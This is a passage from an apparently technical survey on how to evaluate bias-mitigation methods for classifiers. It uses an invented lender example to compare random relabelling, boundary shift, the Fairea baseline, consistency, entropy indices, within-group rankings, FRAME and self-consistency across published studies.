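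Another option is to clean existing labels. In the CelebA collection of celebrity photographs, annotators often disagree about facial features. *ProbLog4Fairness* used cleaned labels for one such feature to check its method, which models how the bias arose. Training on the cleaned labels rather than the originals improved the F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, by about 10 percent. The method worked much better when it corrected for three personal attributes at once than for one, which suggests that the annotators' errors, unlike most planted biases, did not follow a single group boundary.

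### What a planted bias cannot reveal

A planted-bias test shows only how a method performs under the bias that the researcher planted. Most of these studies flip good labels in one group at a constant rate. As in the 2016 test, this favours methods that move a threshold or reweight a group. A bias concentrated on applicants in the middle can change how the methods rank.

A lender would therefore need to know what kind of bias its own records contain. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) looks for label bias by tracing wrong predictions back to the training examples that influenced them most. It also argues that constraints on predictions cannot address errors embedded in the labels. That claim is too strong, because Blum and Stangl proved that an equal opportunity constraint can address such errors. But their proof covers only errors that follow their model, and it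 is difficult to check whether real errors follow it without having some trustworthy labels.

Like RRB, these tests rely on original labels that may themselves be biased. The COMPAS labels, for example, omit crimes for which nobody was caught. Suppose that 300 of a lender's 500 protected applicants are good risks, but past loan officers recorded only 250 of them as good. A researcher treats these records as clean and hides 50 of the 250 good labels. One method undoes this planted bias and accepts exactly the 250, while another accepts all 300 good risks. The test counts no errors for the first method and 50 for the second, although only the second found every good risk. Artificial data avoid this problem because the researcher sets the true labels, but they may not resemble any real group of applicants.

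## Random relabelling as a baseline for comparing methods

A planted-bias test needs labels that the researcher can trust. In *Fairea*, Hort, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed a check that needs only a model's predictions and the usual test data. They change predictions at random, record how the gap between groups shrinks as accuracy falls, and expect any reasonable bias-reduction method to achieve a better trade-off than this baseline.

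### Drawing the line

Fairea picks 10 percent of an ordinary model's predictions at random from both groups and replaces them with the more common label in the data. It does the same with 20 percent, 30 percent and so on up to 100 percent, averaging each result over many random draws. Each percentage gives a point on a plot of accuracy against bias, and a line joins the points. At 100 percent, everybody receives the same decision, so the gap between the groups is zero.

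The expected position of each point is easy to work out. Let $m$ be the share of predictions overwritten, $a-b$ the original parity gap, $\text{acc}$ the original accuracy, and $\pi$ the share of people who carry the common label. Then

$$\text{gap} = (1-m)(a-b), \qquad \text{accuracy} = (1-m)\,\text{acc} + m\,\pi.$$

Both change in proportion to $m$, so the line is straight. Violations of equal opportunity and equalized odds shrink by the same factor as the parity gap.

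The second invented lender had 1,000 applicants, an accuracy of 85 percent and a gap of 20 points. Suppose 350 of the applicants are recorded as good risks, so "bad risk" is the more common label.

| Predictions overwritten | Parity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 points | 85% |
| 10% | 18 points | 83% |
| 50% | 10 points | 75% |
| 100% | 0 | 65% |

For this lender, each point of gap costs one point of accuracy.

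The published code for *Fairea* can overwrite predictions with rejections, acceptances or random labels. All three shrink the gap equally fast, so they differ only in accuracy. If the lender overwrote every prediction, its accuracy would be 65 percent with rejections, 35 percent with acceptances and 50 percent with fair coin tosses. Overwriting with the more common label, here rejection, therefore sets the highest baseline of the three.

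### Five regions and an area

The original model and the line divide the plot into five regions:

| Region | Bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Lower | Higher |
| Good trade-off | Lower | Lower, but above the line |
| Bad trade-off | Lower | Lower, and below the line |
| Inverted trade-off | Higher | Higher |
| Lose-lose | Higher | Lower |

Suppose a method reduces the lender's gap to 5 points. At that gap, the line has an accuracy of 70 percent, so the method makes a good trade-off if its accuracy is 80 percent and a bad one if it is 68 percent.

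Fairea also measures how good a good trade-off is. From the method's point, draw one line straight down to the baseline and another straight across to it. Together with the baseline they enclose a triangle, and a larger triangle means a better trade-off. The method with a 5-point gap and 80 percent accuracy is 10 points above the line. At 80 percent accuracy the line has a gap of 15 points, so the method is also 10 points to one side of it. The area is

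$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 \times 10 = 50$$

square points, or 0.125 if both axes are rescaled so that the line runs from 0 to 1.

This measure favours methods that close most of the gap. Random relabelling leaves the lender with no gap and an accuracy of 80.2 percent, which gives an area of about 116. Boundary shift has an accuracy of 82.6 percent and an area of 155. A method that halved the gap and lost only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy would have an area of 49, less than half that of random relabelling.

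### Why random relabelling passes

Random relabelling easily beats Fairea's baseline because it changes far fewer decisions than random overwriting. To close the gap by overwriting, the lender must reject all 340 applicants it had accepted, which lowers accuracy by 20 points. Random relabelling changes 60 decisions, all inside the protected group, and lowers accuracy by 4.8 points. The two methods also produce very different selection rates, which makes their scores hard to compare.

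The results of Fish and colleagues show the same thing. Overwriting the predictions of their logistic regression on the Census data until the bias fell to 0.4 points would raise the error from 14.8 to about 23.7 percent. Random relabelling reached that bias with an error of 20.8 percent. The same calculation puts random relabelling above the line for all three learners on both the Census and the German data, and it counts as win-win in two of the German cases.

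Boundary shift fails once, with the support vector machine on the German data, where its error was 29.8 percent at a bias of 2.7 points and the line is at 29.5 percent. The German data are too noisy for that difference to mean anything, but on a benchmark that counted passes, random relabelling would score six out of six and boundary shift five. Defrance and colleagues describe Fairea's line as a baseline for the "worst possible" trade-off. That is too strong, since some methods do worse than the line, but it is a low bar.

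A stricter baseline would use random relabelling. Relabelling only some of the 60 people gives another straight line, on which the lender loses 0.24 points of accuracy for each point it takes off the gap, compared with one point on Fairea's line. A method that closed the gap at 75 percent accuracy would be 10 points above Fairea's line and 5.2 points below the stricter one. The stricter line is not right for every purpose, because random relabelling uses group membership to make decisions and random overwriting does not. A method that is not allowed to use group membership could fall below the stricter line for that reason alone.

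### How published methods score

Many methods do badly even against this easy baseline. Hort and colleagues tested 12 widely studied methods and found poor results in 49 percent of cases. In 15 percent, the trade-off between accuracy and bias was worse than the baseline's, and in 34 percent, the method reduced accuracy and increased bias.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, ran a larger test, covering 17 methods, some of them variants of the same technique, on eight tasks with seven types of model. They repeated each combination on 50 random splits of the data and used 11 measures of performance and four of fairness. Performance fell significantly in 53 percent of scenarios overall, and in 66 percent when measured by accuracy. Fairness improved significantly in only 46 percent. The parity gap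 shrank in 59 percent of applications, but the difference in error rates between groups shrank in 24 percent.

Fairea's lose-lose region contained 25 percent of all cases. Reweighting did best overall, with 27 percent of its cases win-win, 50 percent good and 12 percent lose-lose. One version of calibrated equalized odds, a post-processing method, was win-win or good in 13 percent of its cases and lose-lose in 68 percent.

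Methods sometimes fail because they are designed for one kind of fairness and evaluated on another. Reject option classification changes uncertain decisions in favour of the protected group. When Chen and colleagues set it to reduce the parity gap and judged it by parity gap and accuracy, 1.3 percent of its cases were lose-lose. The figure was 22.6 percent when they judged the same version by its average gap in true and false positive rates.

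The study also tested Learning Fair Representations, which had a higher error than random relabelling in the 2016 comparison. The method improved fairness in 71 percent of scenarios but caused a large drop in performance in 89 percent, both the highest shares of any method. On the two Adult tasks, it never had the best trade-off. The 2016 figures were not strictly comparable, but low bias with a large loss of accuracy does seem typical of this method.

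The share of runs in each region should be compared with what chance alone would produce. Chen and colleagues counted every run separately and compared it with a baseline averaged over many runs. Even a method that did nothing would have scores scattered around the original model's average, because each run uses a different split of the data. If the chance variations in accuracy and bias were unrelated, about a quarter of the runs would be win-win and a quarter lose-lose. An overall lose-lose share of 25 percent therefore does not prove that the methods do harm, nor does reweighting's 27 percent win-win share prove that it helps. Reweighting's low lose-lose share is better evidence that it helps. The 53 and 46 percent figures are also more reliable, because they come from significance tests over all 50 runs.

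### A bar whose height depends on the data

*Fix Fairness, Don't Ruin Accuracy* (Nguyen, Biswas and Rajan, 2023) sorted the results of six methods into the same regions. It used four datasets, including Adult and Bank, which records whether a Portuguese bank's clients took out a deposit.

| Region | All four datasets | Adult | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | 13% | 7% | 17% |
| Good trade-off | 41% | 55% | 23% |
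| Inverted trade-off | 7% | 14% | 7% |
| Bad trade-off | 28% | 6% | 44% |
| Lose-lose | 11% | 18% | 9% |

Bad trade-offs were seven times as common on Bank as on Adult. Fairea's baseline may be part of the reason. In the version of Bank that Chen and colleagues used, 87.3 percent of clients had the common label, so a model with about 90 percent accuracy loses less than 3 points even if Fairea replaces every prediction with that label. On Adult, the same procedure lowers accuracy by about 10 points. A method that closes the gap between groups but loses 5 points of accuracy would therefore beat the baseline on Adult and fall below it on Bank. Chen and colleagues also saw the worst trade-offs on Bank, and attributed them to the difficulty of learning from such unbalanced data.

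The line does not work for some measures. If a classifier rejects everybody, its error rate in each group equals the group's share of positive labels. In the Adult data, overwriting every prediction with a rejection therefore leaves a 20-point difference in error rates between men and women instead of removing it. Chen and colleagues had to leave this measure out of their comparison with the baseline.

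Researchers still use the line to rank new methods. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, a 2025 paper on adjusting correlations in the training data, reports that its best version beat the baseline in 79.9 percent of cases, compared with 76.7 and 61.9 percent for two earlier methods. Random relabelling's six out of six is a higher share, but from far fewer cases.

### Settings, seeds and test samples

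Rankings also depend on how researchers train the models. In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh, Gohar and colleagues (2025) re-examined a benchmark that had used a single training configuration and ranked HSIC first. HSIC is a method that penalizes statistical dependence between predictions and group membership. They compared it with six other in-processing methods on seven tabular datasets, varying the random seed, network size, learning rate and batch size.

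No method was consistently best. On the Adult data, two simpler penalties matched or beat HSIC under some settings. With large batches and a high learning rate, most of the methods that had done well elsewhere failed to learn, while two previously unremarkable ones gave good fairness scores. HSIC also lost its clear lead on the small COMPAS and German datasets, probably because it estimates dependence from pairs of people within a batch and the batches there were small. When Ganesh and colleagues kept only the best runs of each method, several methods were competitive on almost every dataset, and all seven were competitive on the German data. They suggest choosing between competitive methods on other grounds, such as running time, theoretical guarantees and the stability of individual decisions.

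Keeping the best of many runs can make a method whose results vary a lot look better than it is. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) guarded against this by choosing models on one set of images and testing them on another. It also replaced the damaged model with a stricter baseline, an ordinary model tuned as carefully as the fairness methods. To reach the top zone, a method had to be more accurate than this model for both groups.

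Many of the 13 methods did not reliably beat the tuned model. DFR was in the top zone on all seven datasets when Tan and colleagues selected the models, but on only two when they tested them. RandAugment, a general technique that randomly distorts training images, was the only method that stayed in the top zone on all seven. Even so, its difference in accuracy between groups was slightly larger than the tuned model's on five of the seven. RandAugment's main benefit was to make the models better for everyone rather than more equal.

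Results also depend on the test sample. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) evaluated eight fairness methods for large language models on the Adult data, first with a balanced test set and then with one that kept the natural mix of people. The measured parity gap was on average 138 percent larger in the natural sample. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) compared two post-processing methods, group-specific thresholds and calibrated equalized odds, and found that each outperformed the other in some benchmark cases.

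Changing the random seed does not always change the results much. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) reran a post-processing pipeline for an early warning system with 20 seeds. Of about 42,000 predictions, the correction for residency status changed 706 in every run, and the correction for age changed 86 in 19 runs and 87 in the other. The randomness came from the program that fitted a logistic regression. Such a model normally has a single best solution, so different seeds produce almost the same model. Neural networks have many good solutions, and a new seed can lead to a different one.

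### A clinical test without a random baseline

Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026), in *FairSelect*, tested 12 techniques, alone and in combination, with seven types of model. They measured gaps between groups defined by race and gender together. Some of their datasets were artificial, each containing a bias that a particular technique was meant to correct. On these, single techniques reduced the equalized-odds gap by an average of 1.8 percentage points and combinations by 3.3.

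They then used real medical records to predict which patients with an irregular heartbeat would have a stroke within two years. The equalized-odds gap shrank in only 22.3 percent of runs with a single technique and 26.2 percent of runs with a combination. On average, the gap grew by 7.2 points with a single technique and 16.3 points with a combination, and accuracy fell in both cases. The techniques had looked much more dependable in the tests with planted biases.

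Random overwriting would have been a useful comparison here, because replacing a randomly chosen tenth of any model's predictions with the common label shrinks its expected equalized-odds gap by a tenth. Most of the runs on real patients did not shrink the gap at all.

Souligne and colleagues also found some good combinations. A random forest with reweighting and a group-balanced ensemble reduced the gap from 6.3 points to 1.4 with no loss of accuracy. But the test set contained only 679 Black patients. If their stroke rate matched that of the whole test set, about 50 of the Black women and 50 of the Black men had strokes. In a group of that size, raising the true positive rate by 4.9 points means correctly identifying two or three more stroke patients. This was also one of the best results from many trials, so it needs to be confirmed on new patients.

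### Passing with noise and a better model

An arbitrary method can also beat Fairea's line if the model is tuned first. Suppose the lender retrains its model with better settings, which raises accuracy from 85 to 87 percent and leaves the gap at 20 points. It then replaces 5 percent of the predictions, chosen at random, with rejections. Accuracy falls to 85.9 percent and the gap to 19 points. Both scores are still better than the original model's, so the result counts as win-win, even though about 17 applicants have lost their loans by chance.

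Random relabelling of the retrained model would still give a result far above the line. An evaluator who instead drew the line from the retrained model would notice the relabelling, because the result would lie exactly on that line.

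## Measures of which people a method changes

Fairea's line shows whether a method's scores are better than those of random changes, but not which people the method helped. Several other measures therefore compare people within each group.

### Comparing people with their neighbours

Zemel and colleagues introduced *consistency* in the paper that proposed Learning Fair Representations. It compares the decision about each person with the decisions about the $k$ people most like them, their nearest neighbours. The documentation for AIF360, IBM's fairness toolkit, gives the formula as

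$$1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big|\hat{y}_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_k(i)} \hat{y}_j\Big|,$$

where $N_k(i)$ is the set of person $i$'s neighbours and $k$ is normally five. An accepted person with three accepted neighbours and two rejected ones contributes a difference of 0.4. The 2013 paper printed the formula without the inner average. Taken literally, with five neighbours, that version gives 1 for rejecting everybody and 0.2 for accepting everybody. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *iFair*, corrected the mistake.

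Consistency can expose random relabelling. The second invented lender rejects 240 of its 300 protected applicants, and random relabelling then accepts each of those 240 with probability one quarter. If their neighbours are also rejected members of the group, the expected absolute difference between an applicant's decision and the neighbours' average rises from zero to $2 \times 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.375$. Consistency over all 1,000 applicants then drops from about 1 to 0.91. Boundary shift accepts 60 people with adjacent scores, so most of them have accepted neighbours and consistency stays close to 1.

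But this result depends on which features define a neighbour. Lahoti and colleagues left out the protected attributes, so a person's neighbours could come from either group. Under this definition, boundary shift gives many neighbours different decisions, because it accepts protected applicants and rejects other people with the same scores. If the two groups are mixed in the same proportions at every score below the old threshold, consistency is about 0.92 for boundary shift and 0.89 for random relabelling, a lead of three points instead of nine.

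A classifier that makes the same decision about everybody has a perfect consistency score of 1, and reversing every decision leaves the score unchanged. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018) raised both objections in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* against Dwork and colleagues' rule that similar people should be treated similarly. A court could follow that rule and still release every defendant, or release only those who will go on to break the terms of their release.

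Accepting very few people gives almost as high a consistency as accepting nobody. If a lender accepts a share $q$ of all applicants at random, its expected consistency is $1 - 2q(1-q)$, which is 0.99 when $q$ is half a percent. Learning Fair Representations had the highest consistency on all three datasets in the 2013 paper. Zemel and colleagues suggest that this is because it preserves information about individuals, but a low selection rate would also produce high consistency.

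Researchers still use and criticise consistency. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) keeps it for its simplicity, but notes a 2025 warning from Waller and co-authors that averaging can hide unfairness and that the choice of distance matters. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, give closer neighbours more weight and report a score for each person, which shows whose predictions differ from their neighbours'. They acknowledge that differences can cancel out. Someone with a predicted probability of 0.5 and two equally close neighbours at 0 and 1 appears perfectly consistent. A person with no neighbours within the chosen distance also appears perfectly consistent, so Zhao and Ng separately report how many people have any.

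### An index of unequal benefits

Speicher and colleagues adapted a measure that economists use for unequal incomes. They give each person a benefit

$$b_i = \hat{y}_i - y_i + 1,$$

which is 2 for a bad risk who gets a loan, 1 for anyone the lender judges correctly and 0 for a good risk whom it rejects. With $\mu$ for the average benefit, the *generalized entropy index* in their experiments is

$$E = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\left(\frac{b_i}{\mu}\right)^2 - 1\right].$$

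It is zero when everybody has the same benefit. It also splits exactly into two parts, one for inequality within groups and one for inequality between them:

$$E = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\left(\frac{\mu_g}{\mu}\right)^2 E_g + \sum_g \frac{n_g}{2n}\left[\left(\frac{\mu_g}{\mu}\right)^2 - 1\right],$$

where $n_g$, $\mu_g$ and $E_g$ are the size, average benefit and index of group $g$.

The second lender wrongly accepts 70 people and wrongly rejects 80. Suppose that 48 of the 60 protected applicants it accepts are good risks. The index then comes out as follows:

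| | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Between groups | Within groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 70 | 80 | 0.0002 | 0.0763 | 0.0765 |
| Random relabelling (average errors) | 124 | 74 | 0.0024 | 0.0863 | 0.0887 |
| Boundary shift | 112 | 62 | 0.0024 | 0.0754 | 0.0778 |
| Everybody accepted | 650 | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0408 | 0.0418 |

The between-group part is the same for random relabelling and boundary shift because both result in 60 extra loans to the protected group. The within-group part rises under random relabelling but falls slightly under boundary shift.

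However, the index contains no information about individuals beyond the number of mistakes of each kind. If $f_+$ and $f_-$ are the shares of all people wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected, then

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1 + 3f_+ - f_-}{(1 + f_+ - f_-)^2} - 1\right].$$

When the two kinds of mistake are equally common, the index is half the label error. The fixed rule that always rejects the same 30 good risks and the perfect predictor that flips 30 percent of its decisions both have an index of 0.15. Speicher and colleagues required that the index not depend on who receives which benefit, a property they call *anonymity*.

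The last row of the table shows a second weakness, which is that the lender can halve its index by approving everybody, although its error would be 65 percent. A proof by Speicher and colleagues uses a similar case, in which random decisions have a lower index than the most accurate ones. For example, a large group of applicants might have identical features, with a fifth of them good risks. Rejecting the whole group is right 80 percent of the time and gives an index of 0.125. Accepting each applicant with probability 0.8 is right only 32 percent of the time, but the index falls to 0.0625. Accepting everyone lowers it to 0.025.

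Splitting the index into between-group and within-group parts is more useful. When Speicher and colleagues varied the threshold for logistic regression on the COMPAS data, the overall index reached almost 0.6, while the between-group part never rose much above 0.01. They then applied an existing method that equalizes the rates at which white and non-white defendants are wrongly labelled as likely to reoffend. As they tightened the constraint, inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily, and at some settings the overall index rose too. A method can therefore close a small gap between groups while increasing a larger inequality within one of them.

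Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, still list inconsistent treatment within groups as a recurring criticism of group measures, and cite the index of Speicher and colleagues as a way to measure it. In their own experiments, they instead report the Gini coefficient, an index from economics, because the usual equal opportunity ratio reflects only the two most extreme groups. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, measure how harm is distributed among subgroups and keep the evidence of who was harmed. A person could use that evidence to challenge a decision, but could not use an anonymous index to do so.

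### Ranking people within their own group

A score ranks applicants even before the lender picks a threshold. In *Reranking individuals*, Goethals, Favier and Calders tested how far fairness methods change this ranking inside each group. They applied seven methods to a neural network on five datasets, using the default settings, and compared the new ranking with the base model's. Their measure was Kendall's $\tau$,

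$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in reversed order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings about 0 and opposite rankings $-1$. These are the values within the protected group for the four methods that produce new scores:

| Dataset and protected group | Learning Fair Representations | Disparate impact remover | Adversarial debiasing | Meta fair classifier |
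|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| COMPAS, African-American defendants | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Dutch census, women | −0.01 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Law students, non-white | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.90 | −0.87 |
| School students, male | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

The disparate impact remover adjusts the features to hide group membership while keeping people's order within each group, but its value of 0.73 on Adult means that about one pair of women in seven changed places. Adversarial debiasing trains the classifier against a second program that predicts each person's group. The meta fair classifier takes a chosen fairness measure as an input. A reversed sign is the more likely explanation for its value of $-0.87$ on the law data, which Goethals and colleagues cite as an example of how random the effects can be. The new ranking's AUC, the chance that a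 random positive case ranks above a random negative one, was 0.122. Reversing the ranking would give an AUC of 0.878, almost the same as the base model's 0.882.

The other three methods, all post-processing, have a $\tau$ of exactly 1 because they change the decisions but not the scores. One of them, equalized odds post-processing, chooses at random whose decision to flip. Random relabelling would also have a $\tau$ of 1, although it accepts people with low scores ahead of people with high ones. Goethals and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a footnote. To detect such methods, an evaluator has to compare the scores with the final decisions.

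### The method that accepted almost nobody

On Adult, Learning Fair Representations accepted only 0.5 percent of people, although 23.9 percent had high incomes. It still did well on the usual two scores, with a parity gap of half a percentage point and an accuracy of 76.6 percent. Rejecting everybody would have been about 76.1 percent accurate.

Within each group, the method's ranking was no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.50 for women and 0.51 for men, but the overall AUC was 0.623. These data contain many more high-income men than high-income women, so a score that ranked every man above every woman, with near-random order inside each group, would also have an overall AUC of 0.62. The method is supposed to hide gender, yet its scores seem to have contained almost nothing else, which Goethals and colleagues do not mention. The parity gap was small because almost nobody reached the threshold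 for acceptance. Even so, the published figures imply that the method accepted men more often than women, at rates of roughly 0.7 percent and 0.2 percent.

The settings, rather than the method, may have caused this failure. In another study of the same data, a tuned version of Learning Fair Representations reached 81.7 percent accuracy and accepted about 17 percent of men and 18 percent of women. The default version is still a good example of what accuracy and parity can miss.

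Goethals and colleagues object more generally to comparing methods with very different selection rates. On the Adult dataset, the rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Learning Fair Representations to 39.3 percent for reject option classification. An employer with a fixed number of jobs could not use either result unchanged. The accuracies are not comparable either. If a classifier accepts 39.3 percent of people when only 23.9 percent have positive labels, it must misclassify at least 15.4 percent of all people, however well it ranks them. Reject option classification was 72.8 percent accurate and the base model 80.6 percent, although both used the same ranking.

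Goethals and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the AUC within each group, or setting thresholds that give every method the same selection rate. The second option also tests the final decisions, so it is better for methods that flip decisions at random. Random relabelling and boundary shift already have equal selection rates when they start from the same base model. Matching the rates would not distinguish between them, but it would stop a third method from looking better only because it accepts fewer people.

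### When a new ranking is a correction

A fairness method may have a good reason to rerank people. If loan officers underrated some women more than others, the base model will have learned the wrong order, and restoring the right one means changing it. Goethals and colleagues include a theorem that makes this precise. Let $p(x)$ be a person's fair chance of a positive label and $S(x)$ the best score that a model could learn from biased records. Separate thresholds on $S$ can reproduce every optimal fair decision if and only if, within each group,

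$$p(x) < p(x') \;\Rightarrow\; S(x) < S(x')$$

for almost all pairs of people. In other words, if bias lowers a group's scores without changing their order, moving the threshold is enough. Reranking is justified only when there is bias within the group.

In their example, income depends on education, and prejudice reduces every woman's score by 10%. A fair threshold of 0.5 corresponds to 0.45 on women's biased scores, so the ranking within each sex can stay the same. By contrast, the loan officers who discriminated only against applicants in the middle band pushed them below weaker applicants. No threshold can select the right people from that ranking, so a good method must rerank the applicants.

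The theorem assumes that the model has learned the biased records perfectly. Real models make mistakes, and a method may improve the ranking by learning better. On Adult, adversarial debiasing reranked many people but raised the AUC from 0.811 to 0.834 for women and from 0.826 to 0.843 for men. Goethals and colleagues accept such cases. They recommend that a method that produces new scores be used only if it improves the ranking within the groups, unless the law forbids separate thresholds or the decision-maker does not know who belongs to which group.

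A fall in AUC is harder to interpret because AUC is calculated from the recorded labels. If those labels are biased within the group, a better ranking may have a lower AUC. Goethals and colleagues assume that the labels are unbiased, and admit that this is hard to reconcile with enforcing statistical parity. For a known pattern of bias, a planted-bias test could show whether a method that lowers AUC is correcting for the bias or ranking people worse. Even without such a test, it is implausible that Learning Fair Representations is correcting for bias on Adult, because recorded income would have to be almost unrelated to which women, or which men, deserve a positive outcome.

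### Five questions about a fairness method

Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, compare each fair model directly with the base model it would replace. Their framework, FRAME, which they revised in 2024, asks five questions. The second lender would answer them like this:

| Question | Random relabelling | Boundary shift |
|---|---|---|
| How many decisions changed? | About 60 | 60 |
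| In which direction? | All to acceptance | All to acceptance |
| What are the new selection rates? | 40% in both groups | 40% in both groups |
| Who was affected? | Rejected applicants at random | Those nearest the threshold |
| Which subgroups were neglected? | None in particular | Possibly those with low scores |

Random relabelling and boundary shift differ only on the fourth and fifth questions. Random relabelling does better on the fifth because it gives every rejected applicant the same chance of being accepted. Only the fourth shows that it ignores applicants' features when choosing whom to accept. To answer that question, an evaluator could train a classifier to predict, from those features, which of the initially rejected applicants a method had accepted. The classifier would do no better than chance for random relabelling and would predict almost perfectly for boundary shift.

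Krco and colleagues used five datasets and tuned the methods to reach similar accuracy and fairness. On every dataset, the overlap between the people whose decisions the methods changed was below 9 percent. This figure is less striking than it sounds, because it divides the number of people affected by *all* the methods by the number affected by *any* of them, so one unusual method can pull it down. On a credit-card dataset, reject option classification changed 0.42 percent of decisions and exponentiated gradient reduction changed 18.41 percent. Even if the second method had affected everyone the first did, the overlap could not have exceeded 2.3 percent. The tuning also did not always produce similar scores. On Adult, exponentiated gradient reduction was 77.0 percent accurate, while three of the other methods were between 81.7 and 83.2 percent accurate.

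Their comparison of repeated runs is stronger evidence, because it compares each method with itself. They trained every method ten times and counted the people whose decision changed in an average run and those whose decision changed in all ten:

| | Adult, average run | Adult, every run | COMPAS, average run | COMPAS, every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject option classification | 11.17% | 11.17% | 13.64% | 13.64% |
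| Threshold optimization | 8.57% | 8.49% | 15.98% | 13.52% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 11.55% | 4.15% | 16.54% | 1.51% |
| Learning Fair Representations | 11.66% | 2.40% | 24.51% | 3.25% |
| Exponentiated gradient reduction | 18.89% | 0.06% | 31.12% | 29.70% |

On Adult, exponentiated gradient reduction changed the decisions of almost a fifth of the people in each run, but hardly anyone's decision changed in every run. On COMPAS it changed the decisions of nearly the same people each time, so the method is not unstable on every dataset. Random relabelling would be easy to detect with this test, because it changes 6 percent of the lender's decisions per run, but the chance that a given applicant is accepted in all ten runs is about one in a million. Other measures track more generally whether a decision stays the same after retraining.

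The methods also differ on FRAME's second question. On Adult, over 37 percent of the changes made by exponentiated gradient reduction and 15 percent of those made by Learning Fair Representations went against the goal of parity, by accepting more men or rejecting more women. Krco and colleagues point out that such changes may help preserve accuracy. Random relabelling makes no such changes, so it looks more efficient than either method.

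The fourth question was which features distinguished the people affected by different methods. The women affected by Learning Fair Representations differed in marital status and education from those affected by adversarial debiasing. But different features stood out when the methods were retrained, so a description of whom a method helped may apply only to one trained model.

For the fifth question, the analysis compared the acceptance rates of men and women in each of ten age bands in the Adult data. Among people under 26, the lower rate was usually less than half the higher one, even though the models looked fair overall. Reject option classification did slightly better for this age group.

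### Levelling down

Reject option classification changed the same people in every run on Adult, but it helped hardly any women. Krco and colleagues give these acceptance rates for models with similar accuracy:

| | Men accepted | Women accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 27.9% | 8.8% | 84.5% |
| Learning Fair Representations | 17.4% | 17.9% | 81.7% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 14.5% | 14.1% | 83.2% |
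| Reject option classification | 9.3% | 8.8% | 82.3% |

Reject option classification closed the gap by rejecting two-thirds of the men previously accepted, while the women's acceptance rate stayed the same. This is *levelling down*, which means reaching parity by making the better-off group worse off without benefiting the other. The results depend heavily on the settings. In the study by Goethals and colleagues, the same method accepted 39.3 percent of people.

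Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain why judging classifiers by bias and accuracy encourages levelling down. Two groups satisfy parity at any shared acceptance rate from 0 to 100 percent, so researchers choose the most accurate one. Reversing uncertain decisions reduces accuracy least, so this usually means moving both groups' thresholds instead of raising the worse-off group's acceptance rate to match the better-off group's.

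Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The hospital can first reclassify Black patients whose predictions are uncertain as high risk, which catches more cancers but leads to some unnecessary scans. If a gap remains, the hospital can close it by reclassifying some white patients as low risk, but then more white patients go undiagnosed and no Black patient benefits. This objection is weaker when the number of places is fixed, as in hiring, because a job denied to one applicant goes to another.

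Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory examples from two popular toolkits, allowing deeper decision trees in one of them. Fairlearn on the Adult data and AIF360 on the German data both raised the worse-off group's rate and lowered the other group's. The standard report would have shown only that the gap had shrunk. They also cite a computer vision study in which most fairness methods found fewer of the true positive cases in every group.

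They recommend reporting each group's rate separately and, instead of requiring equal rates, setting a minimum that every group must reach. For the second lender, a minimum acceptance rate of 40 percent would prevent it from closing the gap by taking loans away from people outside the protected group, but would still allow random relabelling, which on average raises the protected group's rate to 40 percent without taking a loan away from anyone.

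## Measures of whether a decision survives retraining

Random relabelling accepts different people each time a lender runs it, so ten runs of a method were enough to detect it in the last section. The wider problem is *predictive multiplicity*, where several models have nearly equal scores but disagree about individuals. It also affects methods that don't deliberately randomise, because training usually involves random choices and chance partly determines which past applicants are in the training data. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, therefore propose adding a third axis, arbitrariness, to the usual plot of accuracy against fairness.

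### Three measures of disagreement

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, define *self-consistency* as the probability that two models from the same training process give a person the same decision. To estimate it, they train $B$ models, each on a random resample of the training data. If $B_0$ of the models reject a person and $B_1$ accept, then $B_0B_1$ of the $B(B-1)/2$ possible pairs disagree, so the estimate is

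$$1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}.$$

Self-consistency is 1 when all the models agree on how to classify a person and about 0.5 when they split evenly. Cooper and colleagues trained 100 logistic regressions on the COMPAS data and found that all of them agreed about one defendant but split about evenly over another.

If each new run accepts a person with probability $p$, the expected self-consistency is $1 - 2p(1-p)$. A person with a 0.2 probability of acceptance under random relabelling has a self-consistency of $1 - 2(0.2)(0.8) = 0.68$. The second invented lender uses a probability of 0.25, so the 240 protected applicants its base model rejects have a self-consistency of 0.625. If the base model is held fixed, everyone else has a self-consistency of 1, and the average over all 1,000 applicants is 0.91. Boundary shift on the same base model gives everyone a self-consistency of 1, though retraining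 the base model would change some decisions near the thresholds.

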